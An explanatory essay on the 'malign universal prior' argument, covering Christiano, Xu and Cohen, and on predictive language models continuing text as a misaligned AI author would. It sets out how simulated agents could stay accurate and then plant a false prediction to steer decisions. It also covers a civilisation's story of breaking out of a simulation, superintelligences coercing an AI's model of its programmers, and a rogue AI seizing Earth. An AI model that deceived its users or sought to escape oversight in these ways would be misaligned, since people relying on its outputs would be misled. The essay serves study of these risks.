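# Malign simulated agents and the outputs of powerful predictive models

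## What does it mean for an agent inside a prediction to steer it?

A predictor takes in data and assigns probabilities to what comes next, such as the next reading of an instrument or the next word of a document. A good enough predictor may have to take account of beings with goals, because they produce some of the data or appear in one of the explanations it considers. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that beings who exist only inside the hypotheses of an idealised predictor from theoretical computer science could manipulate its predictions for their own ends. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) developed the argument with examples. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) described a related problem in large language models, which may end up predicting the text that a hostile AI would write. Understanding how either problem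 could arise requires knowing how a predictor combines rival explanations of the same data.

### Prediction as a weighted average

In the usual set-up, which *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) also adopts, a string of 0s and 1s arrives one bit at a time. Before each bit, the predictor assigns a probability to 0 and to 1. It uses a set of hypotheses, each a rule that turns the bits so far into a probability for the next one. Each hypothesis has a weight, and the prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. When the bit arrives, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the bit, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

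Suppose two hypotheses, "a fair coin" and "always 1", start with equal weight. Together they give the first result a probability of 3/4 of being 1. After three 1s in a row, the weights are 8 to 1 in favour of "always 1", and the probability of another 1 is 17/18. A single 0 would then rule out "always 1" permanently. We can also track these updates using log loss, which is minus the logarithm (here to base 2) of the probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened. The fair coin has a loss of one bit per toss, or three bits in total, and its weight relative to "always 1" has halved three times.

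The worry about malign agents arises because, in this procedure, a hypothesis keeps its influence if it gives high probability to the right bits, however it arrives at its probabilities. It may model the process that really produces the data, be a table of lucky guesses, or contain a whole civilisation.

### The universal prior

Bayesians have to choose the weights their hypotheses start with, because updating does not determine them. Sterkenburg describes the standard view among Bayesians as holding that no starting point suits every circumstance. But in 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight.

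To make this exact, fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer could run, and feed it coin flips as its input. A particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2^-L. The universal prior gives to a string x the probability that the machine, fed in this way, prints something that begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

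The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would no longer print x if their last bit were removed, so padding a program with junk does not count it twice. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that a program n bits longer than another contributes 2^-n times as much. They add that using only programs that print one definite string makes little difference, because mixing all of them is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to mixing all computable rules that assign probabilities.

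To predict, throw away every program whose output does not begin with the data so far, and ask what share of the remaining weight goes on to print a 1. That share is M(x1)/M(x). Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, offers a toy case in which the data are ten zeros. A two-line Python program prints zeros for ever. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter, so it is longer. Both fit the data, and the shorter one has the greater say. (Some programs stall and print nothing more, so the shares for 0 and 1 can fall short of one; the usual fix is to rescale them.)

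But which program is shorter depends on the machine. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, ten zeros followed by ones is the simpler string. Defenders reply that priors built on different machines converge as data accumulate. Sterkenburg is less convinced, because for any two such priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, and for a given sequence, one can choose the machines to produce any ratio between the two probabilities. A claim that one hypothesis is five bits shorter than another is therefore always relative to some machine, including in the dispute over malign agents.

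The universal prior is also impossible to compute. A program that has run for a million steps without printing anything may still print the right bits, and no general method can identify the programs that never will. A computer can approximate M(x) from below with estimates that never get worse, but Sterkenburg proves that the predictions, which are ratios, lack even this guarantee. An older argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that a better definition would not solve the problem, because for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it never learns. One can construct such a sequence by repeatedly computing the predictor's next prediction and choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The universal prior is therefore an ideal that nobody can run, and how far worries about it apply to predictors that people can build is a separate dispute.

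### A worked example

Suppose a predictor that uses the universal prior has seen 10,000 bits from an instrument, and two programs fit them all. One program, the honest hypothesis, is 1,000 bits long and models the instrument. The other, a steering hypothesis, is 995 bits long and describes a different universe, whose inhabitants choose what the program prints and have so far chosen to print exactly what the instrument showed. The programs' weights are 2^-1000 and 2^-995. Only the ratio of these weights affects the prediction, and it is 2^5, or 32 to 1, in favour of the steering hypothesis.

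The 10,000 correct predictions don't change that ratio, because both programs gave every bit a probability of one, so each update multiplied both weights by the same number. The data do leave other rivals with negligible weight. A program that simply stores the 10,000 bits without compressing them is about 10,000 bits long, so it has about 2^-9000 times the weight of the honest program. Suppose the honest program then predicts that the next bit is 0 and the steering program predicts 1. If no other program has comparable weight, the average gives 1 a probability of 32/33, about 97 per cent, and anyone who acts on that prediction is acting on the bit that the inhabitants of the other universe wanted printed.

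If the instrument then shows a 0, the steering hypothesis is eliminated because it gave that outcome zero probability, and the honest hypothesis is left with all the weight. The mistake adds about five bits to the predictor's log loss. A general bound limits how many such mistakes the agents can cause, but one may be enough if a great deal depends on that bit.

The figures here are invented. If the honest program is five bits shorter than the steering program, the steering hypothesis gets 1/33 of the weight, about 3 per cent. The number of programs also matters, since thirty-two steering programs of 1,000 bits each would have the same total weight as one of 995 bits. Nobody has measured these lengths, and participants in the debate disagree about whether the honest or the steering programs would have more weight.

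### Agents behind the data and agents within it

The inhabitants in the example control what one hypothesis predicts about the data. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist describes reasoning beings inside Turing machines who try to influence what the prior contains, in order to affect other beings who use it to make decisions. Here, steering means printing true bits for long enough that the hypothesis holds weight, then printing a false one where the falsehood serves the inhabitants' goals.

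Steering a prediction takes intent. A bug that changed a program's output at bit 10,001 would mislead the predictor just as agents would, but there would be no reason to expect that bit to matter to anyone. Agents who understood that somebody might be using the predictor could choose a bit that mattered. Nobody would need to run the program containing them, because a program's output is a mathematical fact, like the millionth digit of pi, and the universal prior includes it whether or not any computer ever executes the program.

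Language models involve a different kind of agent, one that belongs to the world the model predicts, and the hypothesis that contains it may be true. Hubinger and colleagues treat such a model as a predictor of what a "camera" would show, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, including people writing, websites publishing, and a scraper collecting and filtering. To predict that text, a capable model needs some representation of the world it comes from, including the text's authors, some of whom may be AIs. If a document's most likely author is a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it deals with, an accurate model will continue the document much as that AI would have.

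An AI author inside a prediction steers it when the AI's aims influence whoever reads the prediction, whether or not the AI intends this. The AI might publish a plausible piece of research because it expects a predictive model to reproduce it for somebody, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues take seriously. But it might also have written only for readers in its own world, and a text that could manipulate them could manipulate a user too. The model need not be as clever as the AI it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues remark that it would be unwise to trust even a human researcher who was doing his best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write.

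We shouldn't expect one remedy to work for both cases. To steer, a hypothesis in the universal prior has to make a wrong prediction at a point that matters, and it loses weight for the error. A prediction of a malign author's text may be completely accurate, so more data and better training only improve the imitation, unless the model was mistaken about who the author was.

### Asking a predictor for useful answers

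People usually want a particular kind of text from a predictive model, such as a proof, a plan or a piece of research, rather than the most likely text in general. They can get it by conditioning the model, which means giving it an observation, such as a prompt, and having it predict what would follow. (For the universal prior, conditioning discards the programs that do not fit the data.) Hubinger and colleagues tried this on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to a research group called the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. Neither text solved the problem, but the added words changed the kind of document the model was predicting. A prompt can only specify what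 an observer would see, and never directly how things are. This matters for the danger from AI authors because a prompt can specify that a document looks like the work of careful researchers, but the model must still infer who wrote it.

Another way to get useful answers is to have a model imitate a person who has help. HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is Christiano's idealisation of this. A human receives a question and may put sub-questions to copies of the same process, each containing a human who may do the same. Suppose the question is whether a town should replace its old road bridge. The human at the top asks one copy what load the bridge can still carry and another what a new bridge would cost. The human in the first copy asks further copies how far the girders have rusted and how heavy the lorries are, then passes an answer back up. The human at the top combines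 the two replies into a recommendation. Each human does only a short stretch of ordinary thinking. Nobody could staff the full tree, because it goes on without end, but it defines the kind of answer that a machine might approximate.

Amplification and distillation is a training scheme that approaches this ideal in rounds. In the amplification step, a human answers questions with the help of AI assistants, and in the distillation step, a new model learns to imitate those answers. The first round starts with a model that imitates what the human would answer alone. To answer the bridge question, the human puts the sub-questions about load and cost to copies of this model. Each copy replies as an unaided person would, perhaps with a rough guess from the bridge's age, and the human combines the replies. After many such sessions on different questions, a second model is trained to give directly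 the sort of answer the human gave with help.

In the second round, the human asks the second model the same two sub-questions. Its reply about the load now accounts for rust and lorry weights, as a reply from a human with assistants would, although the model consults nobody. The new recommendation reflects two layers of consultation, and a third model learns to imitate it. If every imitation were perfect, the model after n rounds would give the same answers as an HCH tree cut off at depth n. From the first round onward, however, an AI helps produce the answers in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a drawback of using the scheme with predictive models, because training on such data makes a model more likely to predict that an AI wrote the text it is given.

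## How could simulated civilisations come to control a universal predictor?

The worked example supposed that a 995-bit program contains people who imitate an instrument and then lie. Christiano's 2016 argument gives reasons to expect such programs. He imagined people building a camera for an AI, conditioning the universal prior on the bits the camera records, and using the predictions for decisions with a lot of money at stake. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case that shows more clearly what a liar could gain. A person will think for a year in a sealed room and then send out some bits. The people outside ask the predictor for those bits at the start of the year and give it the real ones at the end. If they act on the prediction during that year, they are following the advice of whoever controls it.

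### The shortest program can take a detour

A hypothesis that predicts the camera's data by describing the actual universe has to include the laws of physics. It also has to specify which object in the universe is the camera, how the camera turns light into bits, and how it moves through space. These details take many bits to specify, even if the laws take few. Christiano expected the full description to be much shorter than anything existing compression software could produce, but still long enough that some other way of generating the same bits might have a shorter one.

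In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu lists four programs that would all predict what a certain person types next. The first simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, the second simulates the Earth, and the third simulates the whole universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. The universal prior favours shorter programs, regardless of how long they take to run. A program that simulates more can be shorter, because the starting state of a universe may take fewer bits to describe than the state of the Earth on a particular afternoon. But it takes more bits to locate one person's typing in a universe than in a room.

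To show how the fourth program could be the shortest, Xu invents a clumsy programming language called python^10. It works like ordinary Python, except that the interpreter deletes any letter or digit outside quotation marks unless it appears ten times in a row. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, because each letter of "print" must be typed ten times. But Python also has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program, and the repetition rule exempts quoted text. So a programmer can type each letter of exec ten times, put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks after it, and finish in 66 characters.

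This saves only one character, but exec takes forty letters however long the program is. A program with 1,000 letters outside quotation marks would need 10,000 if written directly and about 1,040 with exec. Nearly all the shortest programs in python^10 are therefore ordinary Python programs run through exec. If the designers had given python^10 some security guarantee that Python lacks, those programs wouldn't have it. Removing exec would not help much, because for a long enough task, writing an interpreter for a more concise language and using that would still make the program shorter.

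In Christiano's argument, a simple universe with intelligent inhabitants plays the role of exec. Describing our camera directly may take a long program, but a short program may be enough to describe the other universe, whose inhabitants can then work out the description of the camera themselves. Unlike exec, which runs whatever text it receives, a civilisation chooses its output for its own reasons, and this is the source of the danger.

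### From a few rules to a civilisation

Very small programs can produce complex behaviour. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could run universes hospitable to life. Nobody has seen intelligent life evolve in such a small program, so this is a conjecture. The argument for it is that evolution needs little more than copying, variation and selection, and that a universe can run for any length of time without its program being any longer.

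Most beings with goals have a reason to acquire resources, whatever those goals are. If such beings arise in a hospitable universe, they spread and eventually control most of it. The program that contains them specifies only the universe's laws, its starting state and a rule for reading out bits, and the civilisation develops as a consequence of these.

Suppose that a civilisation eventually finishes physics, which Christiano thought it likely that humans would do within a billion years. Its members then know their universe's laws and starting conditions exactly, and they can try writing them down in every formal language they can think of. In some of these languages, the description will be a short program. If somebody in another universe defines a universal prior using one of those languages, the prior will give that program a good deal of weight. The program's output may depend on what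 the civilisation does, which would give the civilisation a way to affect predictions made with that prior, without any physical contact between the two universes.

### Writing on a channel they cannot see

To use this influence, they have to guess a program's output channel, meaning how it might read bits from their universe. The program could report the state of one cell at regular intervals, whether some pattern is present in a region, or whether the total number of live cells is odd. In Xu's example, the universal prior contains a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could make this program print whatever we wanted by moving iron, but it would hardly matter, because the rule is so long and arbitrary that the program has almost no weight.

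The inhabitants will therefore look for channels with short descriptions. In the Game of Life, for example, the cells that were on at the start are easier to specify than most others, and copying a cell's state is simpler than reversing it. Christiano suggested that the inhabitants write on many channels at once and, where two conflict, choose between them at random in proportion to their weights. They might have to rearrange only a few small regions, and could use the rest of their universe for whatever they care about.

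The simplest channels start reading at the simulated universe's first moment, long before it has inhabitants who could write to them, so physics alone determines the early bits. Xu replies that this counts against honest hypotheses too. An honest program for a camera also has to start reading at a particular late time, so both kinds of program need extra bits to specify a starting point, and some enormous numbers can be specified in few bits. Other channels may read too quickly for the inhabitants to compute a message as they send it. They can instead compute the message in advance and broadcast it at the required speed, or use a slower channel if their physics forbids that.

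### Betting only where it matters

They also need to decide what to write. No method predicts every possible sequence well, and a civilisation that tried to cover them all would gain nothing, but these civilisations don't care about being right everywhere. They can ignore universes without life, and predictors that nobody consults about anything important. They can also ignore versions of the universal prior built on machines that need a long program to describe the civilisations' own universe, since the civilisations would have little weight there even if they predicted perfectly.

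*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano's recipe, in which the agents search other universes for places where somebody is using a favourable version of the prior to make important decisions. They weight each place by how much it matters to them and by how much weight the prior used there gives to their own universe and channel. They then choose a place at random according to those weights and print the bits they expect an observer there to see. The advantage they gain by concentrating on such places is the anthropic update.

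Suppose, for illustration, that our universe contains 2^60 instruments, all equally easy to describe, so an honest hypothesis needs 60 bits to specify which one it is predicting. Suppose also that the agents find that only 2^35 of these instruments feed a predictor worth influencing. If they choose among those at random, each instrument gets 2^-35 of their program's weight. This is equivalent to specifying the instrument with 35 bits, 25 fewer than the honest hypothesis needs.

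The program can be this much shorter because the agents work out for themselves which instruments matter, so it doesn't have to contain that information. They have no advantage for most instruments. But anyone who consults the universal prior about an important decision, on a machine that suits the agents, is in the group they chose to bet on.

Christiano also put the point in terms of averages. Let q be the distribution of data across the places worth influencing, weighted by importance, and let r be the distribution that any rival hypothesis uses. If we draw data x from q and measure log loss, then

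average loss of r = average loss of q + D(q, r)

where D(q, r), the relative entropy, is never negative. Nothing can beat q on average at these places. Agents who print data according to q will therefore tend to gain weight on their rivals, or at worst hold level, as more data arrive. This is only an average, and they may lose at any particular camera. They also have to know q, which involves understanding how other people use a prior that nobody can compute, and nostalgebraist doubts that they could understand it well enough.

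A program without any agents in it could also favour important instruments, but it would have to define "important decision" and "this version of the universal prior" in the machine's own language. One of the main disputes about weight is whether this takes more bits than describing a universe whose inhabitants work it out.

### The lie adds nothing to the program

The objection that a program must be longer to predict correctly and then turn malign than to just predict correctly is right about programs that have the change written into them. In Neth's toy case, printing ten zeros and then switching to ones required a counter. Similarly, a program might model the person in the sealed room honestly for a million bits and then print bad advice. It would contain the whole honest program, about 20 more bits to store when to switch, and the bad advice, so the honest program would outweigh it by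 a huge factor.

In a steering hypothesis of the kind Christiano describes, the program's text doesn't specify when to make a false prediction or what it should be. The program simulates a history in which people work out when a false prediction would benefit them most and what it should be, and then output it. Because the treachery results from running the program, there is no separate instruction that could be deleted to make the program shorter. If anything, making the inhabitants honest would require a longer program.

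Their accuracy up to that point needs no instruction either, since an early mistake would cost them the weight they need later.

It matters how likely such behaviour is, since the laws may leave room for chance, with the program drawing further random bits as it runs. If only one history in a thousand produces a civilisation that tries this, the histories with steering carry a thousandth of the program's weight, which is equivalent to making the program about ten bits longer. Christiano thought that some civilisations would keep predicting accurately for ever, but that most of those able to steer would have some agenda that a false prediction could serve. He considered ten bits a modest penalty, but whether it is depends on how close the program's weight is to that of the honest hypotheses.

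### Would anyone bother?

Xu suggests that a civilisation would find it especially worthwhile to influence which program people in another universe write and run next. A civilisation that could influence this choice might get them to build machines that share its values, or even to run a program that recreates the civilisation itself. The sacrifice could be small compared with that gain. Searching other universes takes a great deal of computing power that the civilisation could have used for things it enjoys, but one search can serve many targets, and some universes will have far more computing power than others.

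Many such civilisations might also exist and want different outputs. If half want the predictor to print 1 and half want 0, their efforts cancel, and since they can foresee this, perhaps none would try. Xu replies that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single simple universe may have most of the influence over any one version of the prior, and that civilisations with different values will often care about different decisions. Xu adds that if they do conflict, a hundred equally strong rivals could each act with a probability of one in a hundred, which gives each a hundredth of the benefit on average. These are reasons to doubt that the influences must cancel, though they don't establish how much would remain. The argument also needs only one interested civilisation that is simple compared with the other programs that fit the data, so most could be indifferent.

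### Christiano's story of a breakout

About five years after his original post, Christiano answered a critique by Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher. Cohen's main objection was that simulated people could never learn how their universe's output channel works. He pictured a Turing machine with separate tapes for input, work and output, with the simulated people living on the work tapes. The machine can write to the output tape but never read it, so the tape's contents don't affect the computation and no experiment inside the computation could detect them. Christiano replied with a story, which he said was not especially realistic, of what this might look like to the people inside.

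They live for an extremely long time, spread through their universe, and discover that their physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. Turing machines mean nothing special to them, but they have simulated vast numbers of other civilisations and know that perhaps one in a million uses something equivalent to define a universal prior. To them, their physics looks less like something that would exist for its own sake than like something a computer scientist elsewhere would come up with when listing all possible programs. So they take seriously the possibility that they exist mainly in the imagination of somebody thinking about induction, and they devote a tiny fraction of their effort, a billion billion years of work, to getting out.

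Much of the simulated civilisations' work is historical research into who uses such predictors, what those people need to decide, and how they connect the predictor to its sensors. The civilisations also look for output channels that have not yet been used. For example, a rule might read output only from particle collisions at an energy that never occurs in nature, so they could build a machine to produce such collisions and encode their message in them. They arrange matter into structures the size of stars, manipulate a physical field at some distinctive point, and build enormous numbers of cameras, in case a rule reads output from one of these. They never find out whether any of it worked. If they conclude that most of their competitors are civilisations like themselves, they may bargain with them early on so that none uses more resources than needed to keep the honest hypotheses in the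 minority.

Christiano accepted that the inhabitants could control only a tiny fraction of the possible output rules, but he replied to Cohen that this should be compared with the fraction that read the pixels of one particular camera on Earth, which is also tiny. The camera's builders knew nothing about the underlying Turing machine and weren't trying to make their data easy for it to read, while the civilisation knows its physics completely and is trying as hard as it can. He thought this gave the civilisation an overwhelming advantage, with some allowance for the camera's being earlier in history and in a less cluttered world. Cohen still thought that effort and intelligence don't help someone who has no evidence about the channel, and that people in that position would have little reason to act on a guess.

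Christiano's comparison answers the claim that control is impossible, since writing on many channels doesn't require knowing which one is in use, but it doesn't show how much weight those channels have.

### Earlier proposals to influence an AI by simulating it

The idea that one mind could influence another by simulating it is older than Christiano's argument, and it began as a proposal for defending people against AI. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that people should publicly promise that if they built a friendly AI, they would have it create a copy of the rogue AI that might have arisen instead, and give the copy the same observations the rogue would have had. In Nelson's example, the rogue wants only to carry out a certain calculation, and is about to convert the Earth into computing hardware for it. The people who made the promise would let the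 copy finish the calculation if it spared humanity, and would switch it off otherwise. A real rogue AI that had read about the promise could not be sure that it wasn't the copy, so it might spare humanity too.

Nelson developed this on a blog. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) appears there above an earlier draft, which works through a case in terms of program lengths. The AI in the draft is a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which predicts by weighing programs and acts to maximise its reward. Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide who builds an AI. Alice would build a friendly one, while Bob would build AIXI by mistake. Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will run a simulated AIXI and show it exactly what Bob's AIXI would have seen.

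AIXI then has two explanations for its observations, one in which Bob won and one in which Alice did. The corresponding programs describe the same world and differ mainly in how they locate AIXI's inputs and outputs within it. One might locate them at the first powerful AI to exist, and the other at the second. Each extra bit of length halves a program's relative probability. Taking over the world gets AIXI a reward of 1 if Bob won and 0 if it is in Alice's simulation, while restraint gets it 0.999 either way. Restraint is therefore the better choice if the probability of being in the simulation is above 0.001, so the threat works even if the "Alice" program is up to about ten bits longer than the "Bob" program.

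Nine years before Christiano's post, Nelson compared a "real" and a "simulated" explanation by how much information each needed to locate an agent's inputs. His simulators were on humanity's side, and they had to arrange for an actual machine to run the copy. He thought the plan was unlikely to succeed. A rogue AI might destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation, its designers might have built in an axiom that it was not, or its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. But he thought the stakes were high enough that the plan was perhaps worth trying. He also found a precedent from 2004, in which the philosopher Adam Elga argued that if Dr Evil might be a duplicate who will be tortured unless he surrenders, he rationally ought to surrender. Elga was not entirely comfortable with that conclusion.

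Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI alignment, described the reverse threat in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. In this scenario, a distant superintelligence simulates a great many AIs like ours. Our AI can't tell itself apart from them, so it concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose contents the superintelligence chooses. This is a serious problem if the AI's goals refer to the causes of what it senses. For instance, an AI designed to do what its programmers really want has to identify the programmers behind the keystrokes it receives, and it might come to believe that they are whatever the simulator has put there.

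Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which he would expect the attack to succeed by default. First, the AI treats itself as part of the world when it reasons about what causes its sensory data. Second, it believes that distant superintelligences probably care about what happens in our part of the universe and follow a logical decision theory. (An agent following such a theory takes into account that other minds may be predicting its choice, so it can treat our AI's model of it as something its decision affects.) Third, somebody can subvert the AI's goals by changing its beliefs about its surroundings. The immediate damage comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, so an AI that never thinks about distant superintelligences is safe from this attack, and Yudkowsky recommended trying to build AIs that don't. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* also advises against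 having AIs think about alien civilisations at all, and includes blackmail among the other dangers.

Christiano's 2016 argument doesn't need the first of these conditions, because a universal predictor only averages over programs and doesn't have to estimate whether it is one of many copies. The argument also doesn't require anyone to run the simulations.

The Arbital page credited Christiano with noticing the problem and at first named it after him, but he asked for his name to be removed. He commented that the issue had almost certainly been clear to others before he wrote about it, probably including Wei Dai and other members of a decision theory mailing list. Another comment traced the use of simulations back to Nelson. Christiano was also more optimistic than Yudkowsky about simple remedies, partly because a predictor that makes only a few errors of this kind is a much smaller problem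 than one that makes thousands. He thought it futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can imagine, and he sympathised with AI researchers who regarded the subject as a distraction until they had dealt with less strange ways for AI to fail.

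## Would the simulated agents outweigh the honest hypotheses?

A civilisation that writes on many channels gets some weight in the universal prior, but it can change a prediction only if its weight is comparable with that of the honest hypotheses. Christiano thought it plausible that such civilisations hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting. To match a billionth, an honest program would have to describe our universe and pick out one camera in about 30 bits, which seems far too few. But the billionth covers everything these civilisations might output, and only part of it goes to the data from our camera.

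### Adding up the bits

An honest hypothesis has to specify the laws of our universe, its starting conditions and a pointer to one sensor, including how to read it and when to start. Call the total length H. The effective length of a steering hypothesis is

S = U + C + B + T

where U is the length of a description of the agents' universe and C is the length of an output channel that they control. B reflects the chance that they bother, so if one history in a thousand produces agents who try, B is about ten bits. T is the number of bits it takes to pick out our data from everything the agents bet on. If they choose among 2^35 data streams at random, T is 35.

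The anthropic update, measured in bits, is A = H − T, the part of the honest description that the agents can leave out. The steering hypothesis therefore has more weight when

A > U + C + B

The agents still have to print our data, so much of the honest description's length also counts toward theirs. Cohen made this point by cancelling the description length needed to locate a camera on Earth from both sides of the comparison. Unpredictable sensor noise also adds the same amount to both lengths. Christiano preferred to think about T directly, as the logarithm of the number of predictions the agents want to influence. He considered T a rather small number, which is hard to judge as the difference between two very large ones, H and A.

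### Xu's guesses

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* roughly estimates some of these quantities. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the smallest figure, reasoning that agents will concentrate on predictors whose machine makes their universe simple. For the starting pattern, Xu guesses that an eight-by-eight block of cells, or eight bytes, could give rise to intelligent life. The smallest known patterns that grow for ever need only ten cells, and a variant of the game has a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself. But intelligence requires much more than copying, and nobody has shown that 64 cells are enough. A rule for reading one cell at intervals adds perhaps two bytes. The total is about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000.

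On the other side, Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that suits a given civilisation, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the other universes and decisions, the agents save 20 to 30 bits for the machine and ten for importance. The table leaves out B and shows which hypothesis these guesses favour.

| Assumptions | U + C, in bits | A, in bits | Heavier hypothesis |
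|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes; a billion for the machine; 1,000 for importance | 128 | 40 | honest, by 88 bits |
| The same, but a million for the machine | 128 | 30 | honest, by 98 bits |
| The same as the first row, but 10 bytes | 80 | 40 | honest, by 40 bits |
| The same as the first row, but 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | 40 | honest, by 7,960 bits |
| The same as the first row, but a million for importance | 128 | 50 | honest, by 78 bits |

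So these factors alone aren't enough, even with the shortest program Xu considers. Xu still concludes that agents probably control a non-trivial part of the prior, because of a further guess about the data. The guess is that anyone using the universal prior for an important decision will have given it observations showing that they use the prior, that the decision matters and which machine they chose. Xu estimates that these observations take up at least a million bytes and infers that any program consistent with them must be at least that long. Specifying a universe would then take only sixteen bytes of the agents' program, leaving nearly a million for making our decision a likely target.

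The million bytes would settle the question if they measured A. If the agents could avoid specifying just a thousandth of that information, they would save 8,000 bits, putting the steering hypothesis 7,872 bits ahead in the first row and level in the fourth. But a program can be much shorter than its output, as a program for the digits of pi is, and where the data are incompressible, the steering hypothesis has to account for them too. Xu admits that the estimate has some cart-before-horse problems. It is also far larger than the factors for machine and importance, which put much the same information at 40 bits. Part of the difference is that those factors start from universes where somebody already uses the prior, while the million bytes start from all programs.

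Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, points out that under the universal prior, a stream of observations might come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust. An honest hypothesis does therefore need bits to specify that ours comes from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Agents who care only about influencing decision-makers never consider the dust clouds, so they need no extra bits for most of the pointer. How many bits this saves depends on how briefly an honest program could describe a decision-maker, which Xu's factors don't address.

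A reviewer of Xu's post similarly complained that none of the objections and replies it discusses compares the number of universes full of agents below a given length with the number of people using the prior below a given length. The reviewer asked for at least an attempt at numbers. Cohen had attempted an estimate in his exchange with Christiano, but it included a figure for guessing the output channel, and the two disagreed about whether the agents could usefully guess it at all.

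### Can the agents guess their channel?

Cohen illustrated his objection about the unobservable output tape by imagining people who know everything about their Turing machine except its output instructions. With ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, each holding 0s and 1s, the machine can be in 80 situations. In each, it might write 0, 1 or nothing, so there are 3^80 possible sets of instructions. If these are equally likely, picking the right set takes about 127 bits, however intelligent the people are. A large structure that looks to them like an obvious beacon may have no special connection to the output.

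Christiano accepted the arithmetic but thought it applied to the honest hypothesis at least as much. None of those 3^80 sets of instructions would print what a camera records. If our physics were the Game of Life, the camera's data would be a pattern of magnetisation on a hard disk, and the disk itself would be a complicated pattern of cells moving across the grid. A program would need many extra instructions to find the disk and decode it. A civilisation could put the same data in many places that are much easier to read, and ignore the rules that nobody could influence. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading a camera that had no simpler counterpart for reading something a civilisation controls.

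Cohen also argued from symmetry. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely one writes a 0, so agents who want the next bit to be 1 seem to have no way of making it more likely. Christiano replied that the agents are trying to affect a whole string, not a single bit. Suppose that the camera's data so far are 0110 and the agents want us to expect a 1 next. They encode the whole string 01101. A program that reads their signals the wrong way round prints 10010, which disagrees with the data at the first bit, so the predictor discards it. The programs that read the signals correctly still fit the data, and they print a 1 next. Resolving the ambiguity takes about one bit for the agents, and Christiano thought it would take the same for an honest program.

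This reply seems right to me for agents who know what data they want to print. Cohen later partly conceded the point. He granted that the inhabitants know one thing about their output, that it is probably simple relative to their world, so writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere prominent would make that string more likely to appear. He still thought this gave them very limited and imprecise control, but after his concession the dispute was about how many bits a good guess takes.

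### Acting one time in a hundred

In Christiano's story of a breakout, the civilisation can reduce the resources it expects to spend by having only a 1 per cent chance of trying to influence the prior. This divides its weight by a hundred, as would making the program about seven bits longer. Cohen objected that randomising doesn't make a bad deal worthwhile. If a pair of shoes is too expensive at $100, buying it with a probability of 1 per cent reduces the expected cost to $1, but it also divides the expected number of pairs by a hundred.

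Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight. Suppose the agents have 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis, so they control 99.9 per cent of the prediction. If they act half the time, they have 500 times its weight and control 99.8 per cent. If they act one time in a hundred, they still have ten times its weight and control 91 per cent, while using on average a hundredth of the resources that always acting would take.

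The seven-bit penalty matters little only if the agents are already far ahead of the honest hypothesis. If they start level with it, acting one time in a hundred reduces their share from a half to about a hundredth, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes is nearly exact. A dominant civilisation would therefore lose little by manipulation, but this isn't evidence that any civilisation is dominant.

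### Could an honest program make the same bets?

Cohen suggested that a program could bet on important decisions as the agents do, without containing any agents who mean to lie. It would search possible universes for data streams that somebody feeds to the universal prior before an important decision, choose one according to its weight, and print it truthfully to the end. This program is still an honest hypothesis, but its pointer takes fewer bits. T is then the same for both programs, so the comparison is between the bits needed to write the instructions for this search and the bits needed to get agents who do the search themselves.

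Cohen estimated these in bits and gave a range that he was 50 per cent confident would contain his estimate if he thought about it for another hour.

| What the program must supply | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A universe where intelligent agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| An output that has not started before they do | 18 | 10–30 |
| A good guess at a channel they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
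| A decision to print data from important places | 15 | 8–35 |
| A decision to lie eventually | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the steering hypothesis | 96 | |
| The same bets, programmed directly | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures the honest program is ahead by 66 bits, so the steering hypothesis has practically no influence. The five bits for lying reflect Cohen's view that 31 out of 32 civilisations that tried to control their output would do so to survive, because they believed somebody would switch off their simulation after a wrong bit. Christiano thought this belief would be bad metaphysics, since nobody needs to be running the program.

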